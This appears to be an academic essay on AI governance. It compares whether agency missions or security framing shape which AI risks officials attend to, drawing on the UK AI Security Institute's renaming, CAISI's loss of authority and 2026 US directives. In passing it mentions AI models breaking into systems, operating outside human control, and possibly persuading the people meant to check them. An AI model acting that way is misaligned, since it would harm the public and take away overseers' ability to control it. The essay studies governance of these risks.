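Bendor and Hammond, who discuss both critics, give two reasons why subordinates may still have influence. Some have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can cause problems for a president. Subordinates may also know more than the president about existing problems, the options and how staff carry out decisions, though presidents can reduce this advantage by paying attention. Wilfrid Kohl compared several models of how presidents deal with subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly where the president and top aides took little interest in an issue or had no clear policy on it.

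An agency's mission should therefore matter least in a few prominent decisions, such as the June licence order, and most in work that presidents don't follow closely, such as choosing which tests to run on a model. Even a direct order may have limited effect. Some American agencies were slow to adopt the word "superintelligence" after President Trump's order, though the delay could as easily have come from paperwork as from resistance.

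### Too few people

Officials may also neglect a danger because they lack the staff to deal with it. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) studied how the American government had implemented two executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They listed everything these texts required officials to do, then searched in October and November 2022 for public evidence that officials had done it.

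Fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements could be verified. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to submit plans explaining their approach to regulating AI had not done so. Roughly half or more of agencies had not published the required inventory of their own uses of AI, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning.

Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, committed leadership and staff, and say vague mandates make the problem worse. They cite an estimate that 60% of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. The results describe the government just before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers may have missed work that agencies kept private. Still, the results suggest that an agency may ignore bias or loss of control because nobody there understands the subject, which is a simpler explanation for some of what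 scholars attribute to mission.

Explanations based on capacity and mission predict different responses to new money. If an agency only lacked people, it should assign new staff to the tasks it had neglected. If its mission was the obstacle, managers will hire more people for the work they already value. Allison gives an example of the latter. In March 1940 General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked its intelligence division to set up a branch for evaluating information. The division grew, but it assigned most of the new staff to its existing work on espionage, and at the end of 1941 it was still almost wholly occupied with preventing subversion.

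Lawrence and colleagues studied a single point in time, so they could not make this comparison. A later conference paper, *Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance* (2026), may help to separate the causes. It considers ideology, authority and capacity as influences on what American agencies' rules about AI cover.

### Bureaucratic politics and military AI

In the 2019 essay, Imbrie says agencies have the most influence when there is no immediate crisis, when officials are drafting or carrying out a policy rather than choosing one, when career staff rather than political appointees make the decisions, and when the issue concerns scarce resources rather than the use of force. Imbrie thought AI broadly met these conditions in 2019, because most leaders did not understand the technology and would have to leave many questions to civil servants and experts.

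Imbrie expected military organisations to resist AI more when it could replace their people or lower their status. They would resist a system that manages a battle by itself more than software that sorts surveillance footage, which helps people do their existing jobs. Imbrie's essay cites the US Navy's decision not to turn an experimental drone, the X-47B, into a regular programme. Imbrie found similar obstacles in China, where leaders have long complained that government bodies hold on to their data, creating "information islands".

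These examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, since most are cases of organisations resisting change. Conditions had also changed by 2026. Presidents and ministers were following frontier AI closely, and the break-ins by AI models that summer made some decisions more like those made in a crisis. By Imbrie's reasoning, agencies should now have less influence over the main decisions but still plenty over how staff carry them out.

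### European words in Nordic governments

In *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (2023), Af Malmborg and Trondal analysed policy documents from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden and interviewed policymakers. They found that the Nordic governments adopted the European Union's framing of AI, but how far they did so, and how they put it into practice, varied with the capacities of their organisations.

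Polcumpally (2023), a summary of the study with the same title, compares this process to securitization because EU officials made the issue seem important and urgent to national policymakers. The comparison stretches the term, since governments often treat an issue as urgent without thinking that anyone's survival is at stake.

Af Malmborg and Trondal's study supports the claim that the same words can lead to different policies in different organisations, but they emphasise capacity rather than mission. One government may have done less with the European ideas because it had fewer specialists, whatever its officials thought their job was.

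### What security professionals say

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked American security professionals how they saw AI. They invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had served in the defence department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies.

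Respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to American national security. Misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72%, and disinformation was for 51%. Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI were each in the top three for 39%.

The mission explanation predicts respondents' concern about adversaries. It fits less well with how seriously they took loss of control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. People whose work had taught them to see only human enemies would probably have given lower estimates.

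Respondents' views on what governments should forbid are also mixed evidence that an agency's mission shapes what it sees. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Banning AI in mass surveillance was the least popular limit on the list, as one might expect from people who work with intelligence agencies, but 52% still supported it.

None of this shows that security work gave respondents their views. To find out, researchers would have to ask civilian officials the same questions, for instance at a labour department or a consumer regulator. If 72% of them also named misuse, the security agencies' missions would not explain that answer. The wording of the question matters too. It asked about threats to national security, so even a civil-rights lawyer might have put misuse first.

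Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also recruited people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that those who already considered AI important were probably more likely to take part. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. People also choose careers that suit their views, so even a clear difference between security and civilian officials would not prove that their agencies had caused it. A stronger study would question the same people before and after they changed agencies, as Miles informally did with one budget examiner.

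Many respondents took loss of control seriously but said that no framework existed for acting on a warning sign. This suggests that an agency's mission may affect what its staff can do about a danger more than it affects what they privately notice. Many government staff could therefore worry about loss of control without anyone being responsible for addressing it.

### Telling the two explanations apart

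The way a government describes AI and the agency it puts in charge often change together, so it is hard to tell which had an effect. A minister who calls AI a security matter may also hand it to a security agency. The American security commission's report and President Biden's executive order differed in both wording and author.

Cases in which either the agency or the vocabulary changes, but not both, are more informative. The British government came close to this when it renamed UK AISI without replacing the institute. The opposite case would be a government that moved a task to another agency but kept describing it the same way. The American government's reallocation of AI tasks in 2026 fits less well, because officials also changed their vocabulary that year.

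The table below shows what each theory predicts in these two situations. It uses the Copenhagen School's version of securitization theory because the Paris School would often agree with the mission explanation. The predictions apply best to the first year or two. After that, new words may have attracted different recruits and budgets, which can change the mission.

| Change | Question | Securitization theory predicts | Agency mission predicts |
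|---|---|---|---|
| New words, same agency | Which risks do officials see? | If the audience accepts the new description, officials give priority to risks that fit it | Staff use the new words in reports but run much the same tests as before |
| New words, same agency | Who gains authority? | Whoever the audience trusts to deal with the threat, including people outside the agency | Existing managers and specialists, who use the new words to ask for money |
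| New words, same agency | Which exceptional measures become acceptable? | Measures that the audience would previously have rejected | Mostly measures that staff already know how to carry out |
| Same words, new agency | Which risks do officials see? | Much the same risks as before | Risks that fit the new agency's core task |
| Same words, new agency | Who gains authority? | The new agency takes over the task but gets no special powers | The new agency's dominant profession, which decides what counts as a problem |
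| Same words, new agency | Which exceptional measures become acceptable? | None, unless someone persuades the audience that there is a new threat | The new agency's usual tools, such as secrecy in an intelligence agency, even if nobody has argued for them in public |

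## Whether a security label changes which risks are seen

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but kept the same organisation, chair and parent department. Researchers can therefore study the effect of the word "security" almost in isolation. If the label guided officials' attention, their tests should have shifted towards threats from criminals and hostile states. The tests should have stayed much the same if the existing mission mattered more.

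### What the government dropped and added

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials. The UK government said in its press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, and promised cooperation with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

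Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with adding a new team, and it is consistent with dropping bias as a topic only if staff had not been working on it.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other parts of the department would deal with bias, for example through a competition that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. He also warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. So the minister who chose the word "security" used it for some dangers that have no human adversary.

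Several organisations objected to the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the narrower approach could leave out a whole range of harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "downgrade" of ethics and feared that big internet companies would decide what data to train AI on. The American Center for AI Policy was less concerned that the institute had dropped its focus on bias than that it might neglect systems that go wrong by themselves.

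The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, made a complaint that did not mention bias. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that UK AISI might examine military uses of AI, but warned that it could approve systems after superficial checks "under the banner of security". Frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. Khlaaf therefore wanted independent evaluators with no industry partnerships. The press release about the new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic.

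If Khlaaf is right, a security label can lead officials to miss even security risks, because officials who are eager to use a system have less reason to look for its faults. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this has happened. Military use appears in no title on the AI Security Institute's blog up to October 2026, but the institute might keep work on it secret.

The critics thought the change narrowed the institute, whereas OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. Both readings are partly right, because the government added crime to the institute's remit and removed bias from it.

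### Whether bias had been a priority

The government told its critics that it had removed nothing from the institute's priorities. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025), a spokesperson for Kyle's department said that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

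The founding documents contradict the spokesperson. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the science department (DSIT) presented to Parliament, set out four areas for early tests: abilities that malicious people could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

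Staff at the AI Safety Institute did test for bias. They invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, playing the part of a friend, to recommend careers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4% when the parents were affluent, but diplomat in 13% and historian in 74% when they were less affluent. Staff also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

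However, bias seems to have faded from the institute's work well before the renaming. Staff presented early work on bias at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, among demonstrations that the institute did not consider robust research. By February 2024 they planned to focus on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards. None of the about 25 posts listed on its blog from the year before the renaming has bias in its title. Titles are a crude guide, since the career test appeared in a post called "Our approach to evaluations". The institute also publishes only part of its results.

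The spokesperson was wrong about the institute's stated priorities but roughly right about its recent work. Bias had begun to disappear from that work under a Conservative government, while the institute still had "safety" in its name, so the security label cannot have caused the decline. The announcement excluded a subject that the institute was already neglecting. A researcher who wanted to return to the career test in 2024 would have had to find time for it, and after February 2025 would also have had to explain why a minister's statement did not apply.

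### What staff studied afterwards

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covered six kinds of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, the influence of AI on people's thinking, and the resilience of society.

The new description did come with new work on crime, which followed directly from the announcement. With help from other parts of government, staff wrote requests for criminal advice, such as how to embezzle money without an employer's auditors noticing. They put these requests to various models and graded how much help each one gave. Two months later, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), the institute was advertising for someone to lead the work on criminal misuse.

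The rest of the plan fits the critics' fears less well. Staff intended to study people relying too heavily on AI, emotional bonds with chatbots, and changes in the job market, all of which can arise without an enemy. The work on the resilience of society was new in 2025. The institute also did not abandon research on systems that go wrong by themselves, as the Center for AI Policy had feared it would. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend.

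The wording did change. The subjects the department had called "societal impacts" in 2023 now fell mainly under "societal resilience" and "human influence", and "resilience" is typical of risk-based security language. The plan also described a possible effect on jobs as "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market". Staff seem to have described subjects they already cared about in language that suited the institute's new name, as the mission explanation predicts. But the same words were common in government long before 2025, so the new name may not have caused the change.

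The change in how career advice was tested shows more clearly what was lost. The May 2025 plan included a study of whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The earlier test had measured whether the career advice a teenager received depended on their sex and parents. A model that steered poorer teenagers towards lower-paid jobs they went on to enjoy, for example, could do well in the new study and badly on the old test.

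In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and two other universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

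The AI models changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

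These findings matter to elections and charities as much as to national security. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a political campaign with better AI could defeat one with a stronger case. They also mention disinformation, scams, and AI systems that might persuade the people who are supposed to check them. The study could be defended as research on either security or society, and in 2023 the department had listed persuasion under both headings.

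Biased career advice is much harder to describe as an attack than persuasion is, which may be why the institute kept persuasion in its programme and dropped bias. If so, a security label leaves room for social harms that somebody could use as a weapon or that could disrupt the whole country, but less room for harms that fall on particular groups. This is a guess based on one institute, but researchers could check it at others.

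### A new name and a new instruction

Nobody can tell from the British case alone how much the word "security" contributed to the exclusion of bias, because Kyle announced the exclusion and the name change together. The government could have done either without the other.

AI models were also changing, and Kyle's letter described 18 months of rapid improvement in the abilities most relevant to national security. Models that were better at hacking gave staff a reason to test hacking more, whatever the institute was called. The institute may also have moved within government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, although the institute's own website still places it in the science department. Later evidence is therefore less useful for isolating the effect of the new name.

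A securitization theorist could also object that this case is not a proper test of the theory. Kyle spoke of serious risks to citizens and institutions but did not claim that anyone's survival was at stake or ask to break any rules. By the Copenhagen School's standards, the announcement was hardly a securitizing move. The case therefore tests a weaker claim, that the word "security" shifts officials' attention even without talk of an existential threat. The agency's mission better explains the subjects that staff continued to study, while the new label and the team that came with it probably explain the work on crime.

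### "Safety" in European, American and Chinese texts

Governments may also mean different things when they use the same word. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI policy from the European Union, the United States and China. The texts, which Guo and Zhang date to 2023–2025, include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

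Guo and Zhang argue that governments that all talk about safety and risk regulate AI so differently because their existing institutions lead them to see it as different things. In their account, European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to improve, and Chinese officials as part of the infrastructure that keeps society stable. This resembles the mission explanation, applied to a whole government instead of a single agency.

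To test the idea, they measured which words appeared near "safety". They moved a window of 15 words or set phrases through the texts one step at a time, and counted how many windows contained both "safety" and some other word. Common words often appear together by chance, so they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which corrects for this:

NPMI = log<sub>2</sub>[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log<sub>2</sub> P(x, y)

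P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and P(x, y) is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other.

Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, and "safety" appears in 100 of them, "health" in 50, and both words in 20. If the words were distributed independently, both would appear in about 5 windows, so they occur together four times as often as expected. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, and dividing that by −log<sub>2</sub>(0.02), about 5.6, gives a score of 0.35.

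The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials think of AI safety the way they think of the safety of machinery or medical devices, American officials think of it as good engineering, and Chinese officials think of it as social order.

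The table gives these results and a few others. Its last two columns help show how much evidence supports each score. For example, 73% of the windows with "health" also contained "safety", compared with the 22% expected by chance.

| Texts | Word near "safety" | NPMI | Windows with the word | Share that also contain "safety" | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.52 | 975 | 73% | 22% |
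| EU | security | 0.32 | 866 | 53% | 22% |
| US | robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 93% | 14% |
| US | reliability | 0.34 | 15 | 80% | 14% |
| US | harm | 0.18 | 657 | 22% | 14% |
| China | stability | 0.24 | 135 | 95% | 37% |
| China | evaluation | 0.23 | 105 | 94% | 37% |
| China | rights and interests | 0.23 | 75 | 100% | 37% |

### One mention of robustness

A word that appears once in a text falls into 15 successive windows. The American results for "robustness" and "reliability" each rest on 15 windows, or about one mention, and both could come from a single sentence. If so, without that sentence the American texts would have had a different nearest neighbour, and Guo and Zhang would have had much less support for the claim that Americans treat safety as engineering. "Harm" appeared 72 times, so its link with "safety" is better supported, but the link is weak and fits almost any theory of what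 safety means.

The European result is much firmer. "Health" appeared 83 times, usually close to "safety". But "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law, and the AI Act repeatedly refers to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights together. The association is therefore better evidence of the drafters' legal tradition than of which dangers worried them most.

The Chinese evidence is somewhere in between. "Stability" appeared at least nine times, nearly always near *anquan*. But *anquan* appeared in more than a third of all windows, which keeps every score low. "Rights and interests" always appeared near *anquan* and still scored only 0.23, almost the same as "stability". A researcher who began with that result could have argued that Chinese officials connect safety with people's rights. Guo and Zhang discuss the association but interpret it as a way of making stability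 seem legitimate.

The three sets of results are also hard to compare. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a fairer comparison would have combined the two words in the European and American texts. The windows may not be equivalent either. Judging by the published scores, the American texts produced only about 2,000 windows, although Biden's order alone contains many times that many words. Guo and Zhang probably removed most ordinary words before they counted, so a window of 15 terms could span several sentences.

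Even a reliable map of words would not show which risks officials see. Guo and Zhang expected "bias" to appear near "safety" in the American texts, but it is not among the 20 nearest neighbours. Yet American officials had not overlooked unfair treatment, and wrote about it more often than about safety. Their texts use "bias" 30 times and "discrimination" 49 times, compared with 26 times for "safety".

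The American texts are also out of date. They seem to come largely from the Biden years, before the government revoked the 2023 order and before the security memorandum and licence order of June 2026. Applying the same method to this year's texts might well put "security" or "adversary" nearer the centre.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and that officials may act differently. This is in tension with their boldest conclusion, that governments regulate such different things that technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules. Engineers in all three places could still agree on how to test whether a model helps someone make a virus, even if their laws classify the test as a matter of health, reliability or stability.

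Their study also lacks a comparison that would test the effect of a security label. They assume all three governments have already securitized AI and ask what happened next. To find out whether security talk changed the meaning of "safety", they would have needed to compare texts from before and after that talk began.

### Security talk as a reason to build AI

British officials used the word "security" mostly to justify testing AI, while Chinese leaders used it to encourage people to build more AI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argued from official Chinese discourse that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Chinese leaders had long been anxious about their country's technological weakness and the security of their own rule, and rivalry with other great powers made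 these worries more pressing.

The security label in this case drew attention to the danger of having too little AI. Zeng thought the label helped to convince people in China but could backfire if policy became too nationalistic and inward-looking, which might harm the country's AI industry and its hopes of leading the field.

Zeng's account shows that the threat officials have in mind matters more than whether they treat AI as a security matter. Officials who fear that a model is dangerous will look for faults in it, while officials who fear that a rival has a better one may regard that search as a delay, even though both groups may use the word "security". However, Chinese local governments and companies also had economic reasons to invest in AI, and a study of official discourse cannot show how many of them would have done so without any talk of security.

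Both fears can also arise from the same event. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the American chatbot's success makes Chinese leaders anxious about losing ground to the United States and about ideas that could weaken the regime. They respond by regulating generative AI to protect stability at home while speeding up their own development of it. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then causes similar anxiety in the United States.

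This history explains the link between *anquan* and stability better than word counts can. A chatbot produces text on any subject for millions of people, so a government that controls what people may publish would immediately see that text as a political danger. An American standards engineer might worry first about the chatbot's wrong answers.

The Chinese rules cover more than risks to the regime, however. The measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require companies to uphold "core socialist values", but also to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics. Chinese regulators thus included in their written rules a risk that the British government excluded from its security institute's remit, though the text does not show how seriously they enforce this requirement.

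### Security in a European market law

The European Union is a useful contrast because it has limited powers over defence and has mostly regulated technology as part of its single market. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argues that security concerns were nevertheless entering this regulation. Mügge deliberately uses "securitization" loosely, to mean putting a security view of a technology ahead of views based on, for example, individual rights or economic gain, even if nobody claims that survival is at stake.

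The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, left out military AI, but security arguments reached the law by other routes, including policing. The proposal banned most public uses of AI to identify people at a distance, such as recognising faces in the street, but made exceptions for law enforcement. Privacy campaigners and members of the European Parliament objected strongly.

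The other route was foreign policy. The EU had presented its approach to AI as a "human-centric" alternative to light regulation in America and state surveillance in China. Many Americans saw AI mainly as part of a contest with China and thought Europe should join an alliance led by the United States. If Europeans accepted this view, Mügge argued, they would have less freedom to write their own rules and would share technology more reluctantly with countries outside the alliance. Officials would also find it hard to judge how far to go, because almost any of AI's many uses could seem relevant to security, and the companies that know most about these uses may profit from exaggerating the danger.

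In 2022, Mügge considered the struggle undecided. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lets police use live face recognition in public for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Lawmakers had argued over face recognition for about three years, so they certainly knew about the risk to privacy. They accepted some of that risk to meet the needs of the police. Security arguments can therefore lead officials to give a risk less weight even when they know about it. The exclusion of military systems may instead keep officials from ever learning of a risk, because those who enforce the Act have no duty to look for bias or invasions of privacy in those systems.

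In the word counts, "health" may be so close to "safety" in the European texts partly because the drafters had left defence to national governments. If a researcher added French or Polish defence policies to the sample, "safety" in the European texts might seem less about safe products.

### Attention and wording

Only the British case includes much evidence of how officials spent their time. UK AISI's staff wrote new tests for criminal advice after the announcement, while no new public test for bias followed the one from early 2024. The European case shows what lawmakers decided after a long argument, and the studies of China connect official fears with broad policies. Guo and Zhang's results concern only wording, and their American evidence is too thin to support much even about wording.

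The evidence is weakest on risks that officials never mention. When staff stop writing about bias, they may have stopped noticing it, passed it to another department, or kept worrying about it in private. Published tests cannot show which of these happened, but interviews and internal records might. Comparing the staff hours spent on each kind of risk before and after February 2025 would be more informative than reading press releases.

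A comparison with a similar body that kept its name would also help. Australia's institute, which signed an agreement with its British counterpart in May 2026, still has "safety" in its title. If its staff test hiring tools and career advice for discrimination, the British label may have mattered more than it now appears. If, like the British staff, they spend most of their time on hacking and biology, the likelier causes of that focus are the models' abilities and the specialists such institutes hire.

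## Who gains authority when AI becomes a security issue

The American counterpart of UK AISI has changed its name twice, and responsibilities in Washington have also shifted. Between June 2025 and December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Director of National Intelligence each took on new work on frontier AI. CAISI, the civilian centre that already tested models, lost influence.

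### The renaming of 2025

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet most of the tasks it listed for the centre concerned national security. Staff would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and lead the government's unclassified tests of dangerous abilities, leaving classified tests to others.

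Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the opposite view, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. The second view better fits what has happened to testing. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources familiar with the centre who said its staff had kept testing frontier models as they had under President Biden.

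Security language therefore came into use almost a year before anyone else took over the work. Until then the same staff kept doing it, as the agency mission explanation predicts when only the language changes.

### Mythos and the June directives

The Treasury had not been a leader on AI policy before April 2026. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. He later described the model's abilities as a "step function change", or sudden jump. These details come from *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government.

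The administration then argued for months over how to respond, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an early version of the order, and Trump postponed the signing in May. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defended the final version on the grounds that the models could now find unknown software flaws by themselves, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with very little human help.

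Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government early access and help it choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model next.

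Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. It would work with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for flaws, check that they were real and help decide which repairs should go out first.

The Commerce Department got only a consulting role on the test and the access scheme, acting through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The NSA's director must consult a shorter list of officials about covered models, and that list omits Commerce. Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. The White House addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary.

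| Body | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its director designates covered models; helps design the classified test and the access scheme | Works with companies to protect advanced AI from theft; helps write standard test methods for national security uses |
| Treasury | Forms the clearinghouse; helps design the test and the access scheme | Contributes to a joint strategy on AI risks |
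| CISA | Issues binding cyber-defence directives to civilian agencies; helps design the test and the access scheme | Not named, though its parent department contributes to the strategy |
| Commerce, including NIST | Consulted on the test and the access scheme | Not named |
| Director of National Intelligence | Not named | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI; helps write the test methods |
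| Energy | Not named | Applies AI to national security; helps plan secure computing facilities and a test range |

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision on covered models. That decision matters less than it would under a licensing system, because a company can release a covered model without permission. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the aim as visibility without a formal approval process.

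Some of the new authority also came without money. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the order, which gives it a part in nearly every task. But the office has only a few dozen staff, and Government Executive (2026) reported departures and a sharp fall in morale, partly because of its handling of AI and cybersecurity.

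The classified test covers only hacking. Neither directive tells an agency to test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although Lutnick had named both risks among CAISI's priorities a year earlier. CAISI kept that work largely by default.

### What CAISI lost

CAISI's troubles began before the order. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down part of a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without giving a reason.

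Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. According to most accounts, Fall resigned, but a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China (Khanna, 2026) cites reports that the White House forced both directors out. NIST's director has since run the centre as well.

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

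The pause was narrower than some later accounts suggest. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August. It also includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

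The public's loss is harder to establish. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The loss may be smaller than it sounds for American models because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public reports on the tests. The centre had published by choice, so officials could stop without breaking any promise.

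In the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), two anonymous former officials also said that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

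It has little money. The Associated Press put its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put it at $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and said the British institute had almost six times as much. Both accounts imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

Congress could strengthen the centre, whose tasks are not set by law. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer also reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, on the grounds that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and might give safety too little weight. Their reasoning is similar to Wilson's about agency missions.

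### The October task force

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which their companies would largely police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By early November the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept to the accord. At least some authority over frontier AI therefore stayed with the companies that build it.

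Five days after the meeting, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The director's office coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, but the task force's membership is broader. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

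Although the intelligence chief has taken charge of AI, its work does not look much like espionage. Trump told it to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. By mid-October it was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

The day after the announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the new group. The agency kept its tasks under the June order, however, so it lost a role in the group's discussions more than any formal power.

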